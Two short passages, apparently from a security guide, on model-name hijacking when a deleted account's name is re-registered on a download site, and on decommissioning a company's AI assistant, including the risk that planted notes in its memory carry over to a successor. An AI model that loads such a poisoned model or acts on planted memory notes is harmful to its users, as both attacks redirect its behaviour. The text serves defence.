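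Strangers can also take over abandoned names, as Carlini and colleagues showed with lapsed domains. The same can happen to a model name if a download site lets a new user register the name of a deleted account. Software that loads the model by name would then fetch whatever file the new user uploaded under that name. A publisher can prevent this by keeping the account and leaving a notice on the model's page. Users can protect themselves by storing their own copy of the model and checking its hash.

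When the wholesaler retires its assistant, IT should revoke every credential and cancel scheduled jobs. Once the period for investigating old incidents has passed, IT should delete the retrieval index, the memory and their backups, and the contractor should delete its copies of the session logs. If the wholesaler wants its saved notes in the next assistant, a clerk should read them first, because importing them would also copy any planted note that nobody has found, with a new date and the wholesaler as its apparent source.
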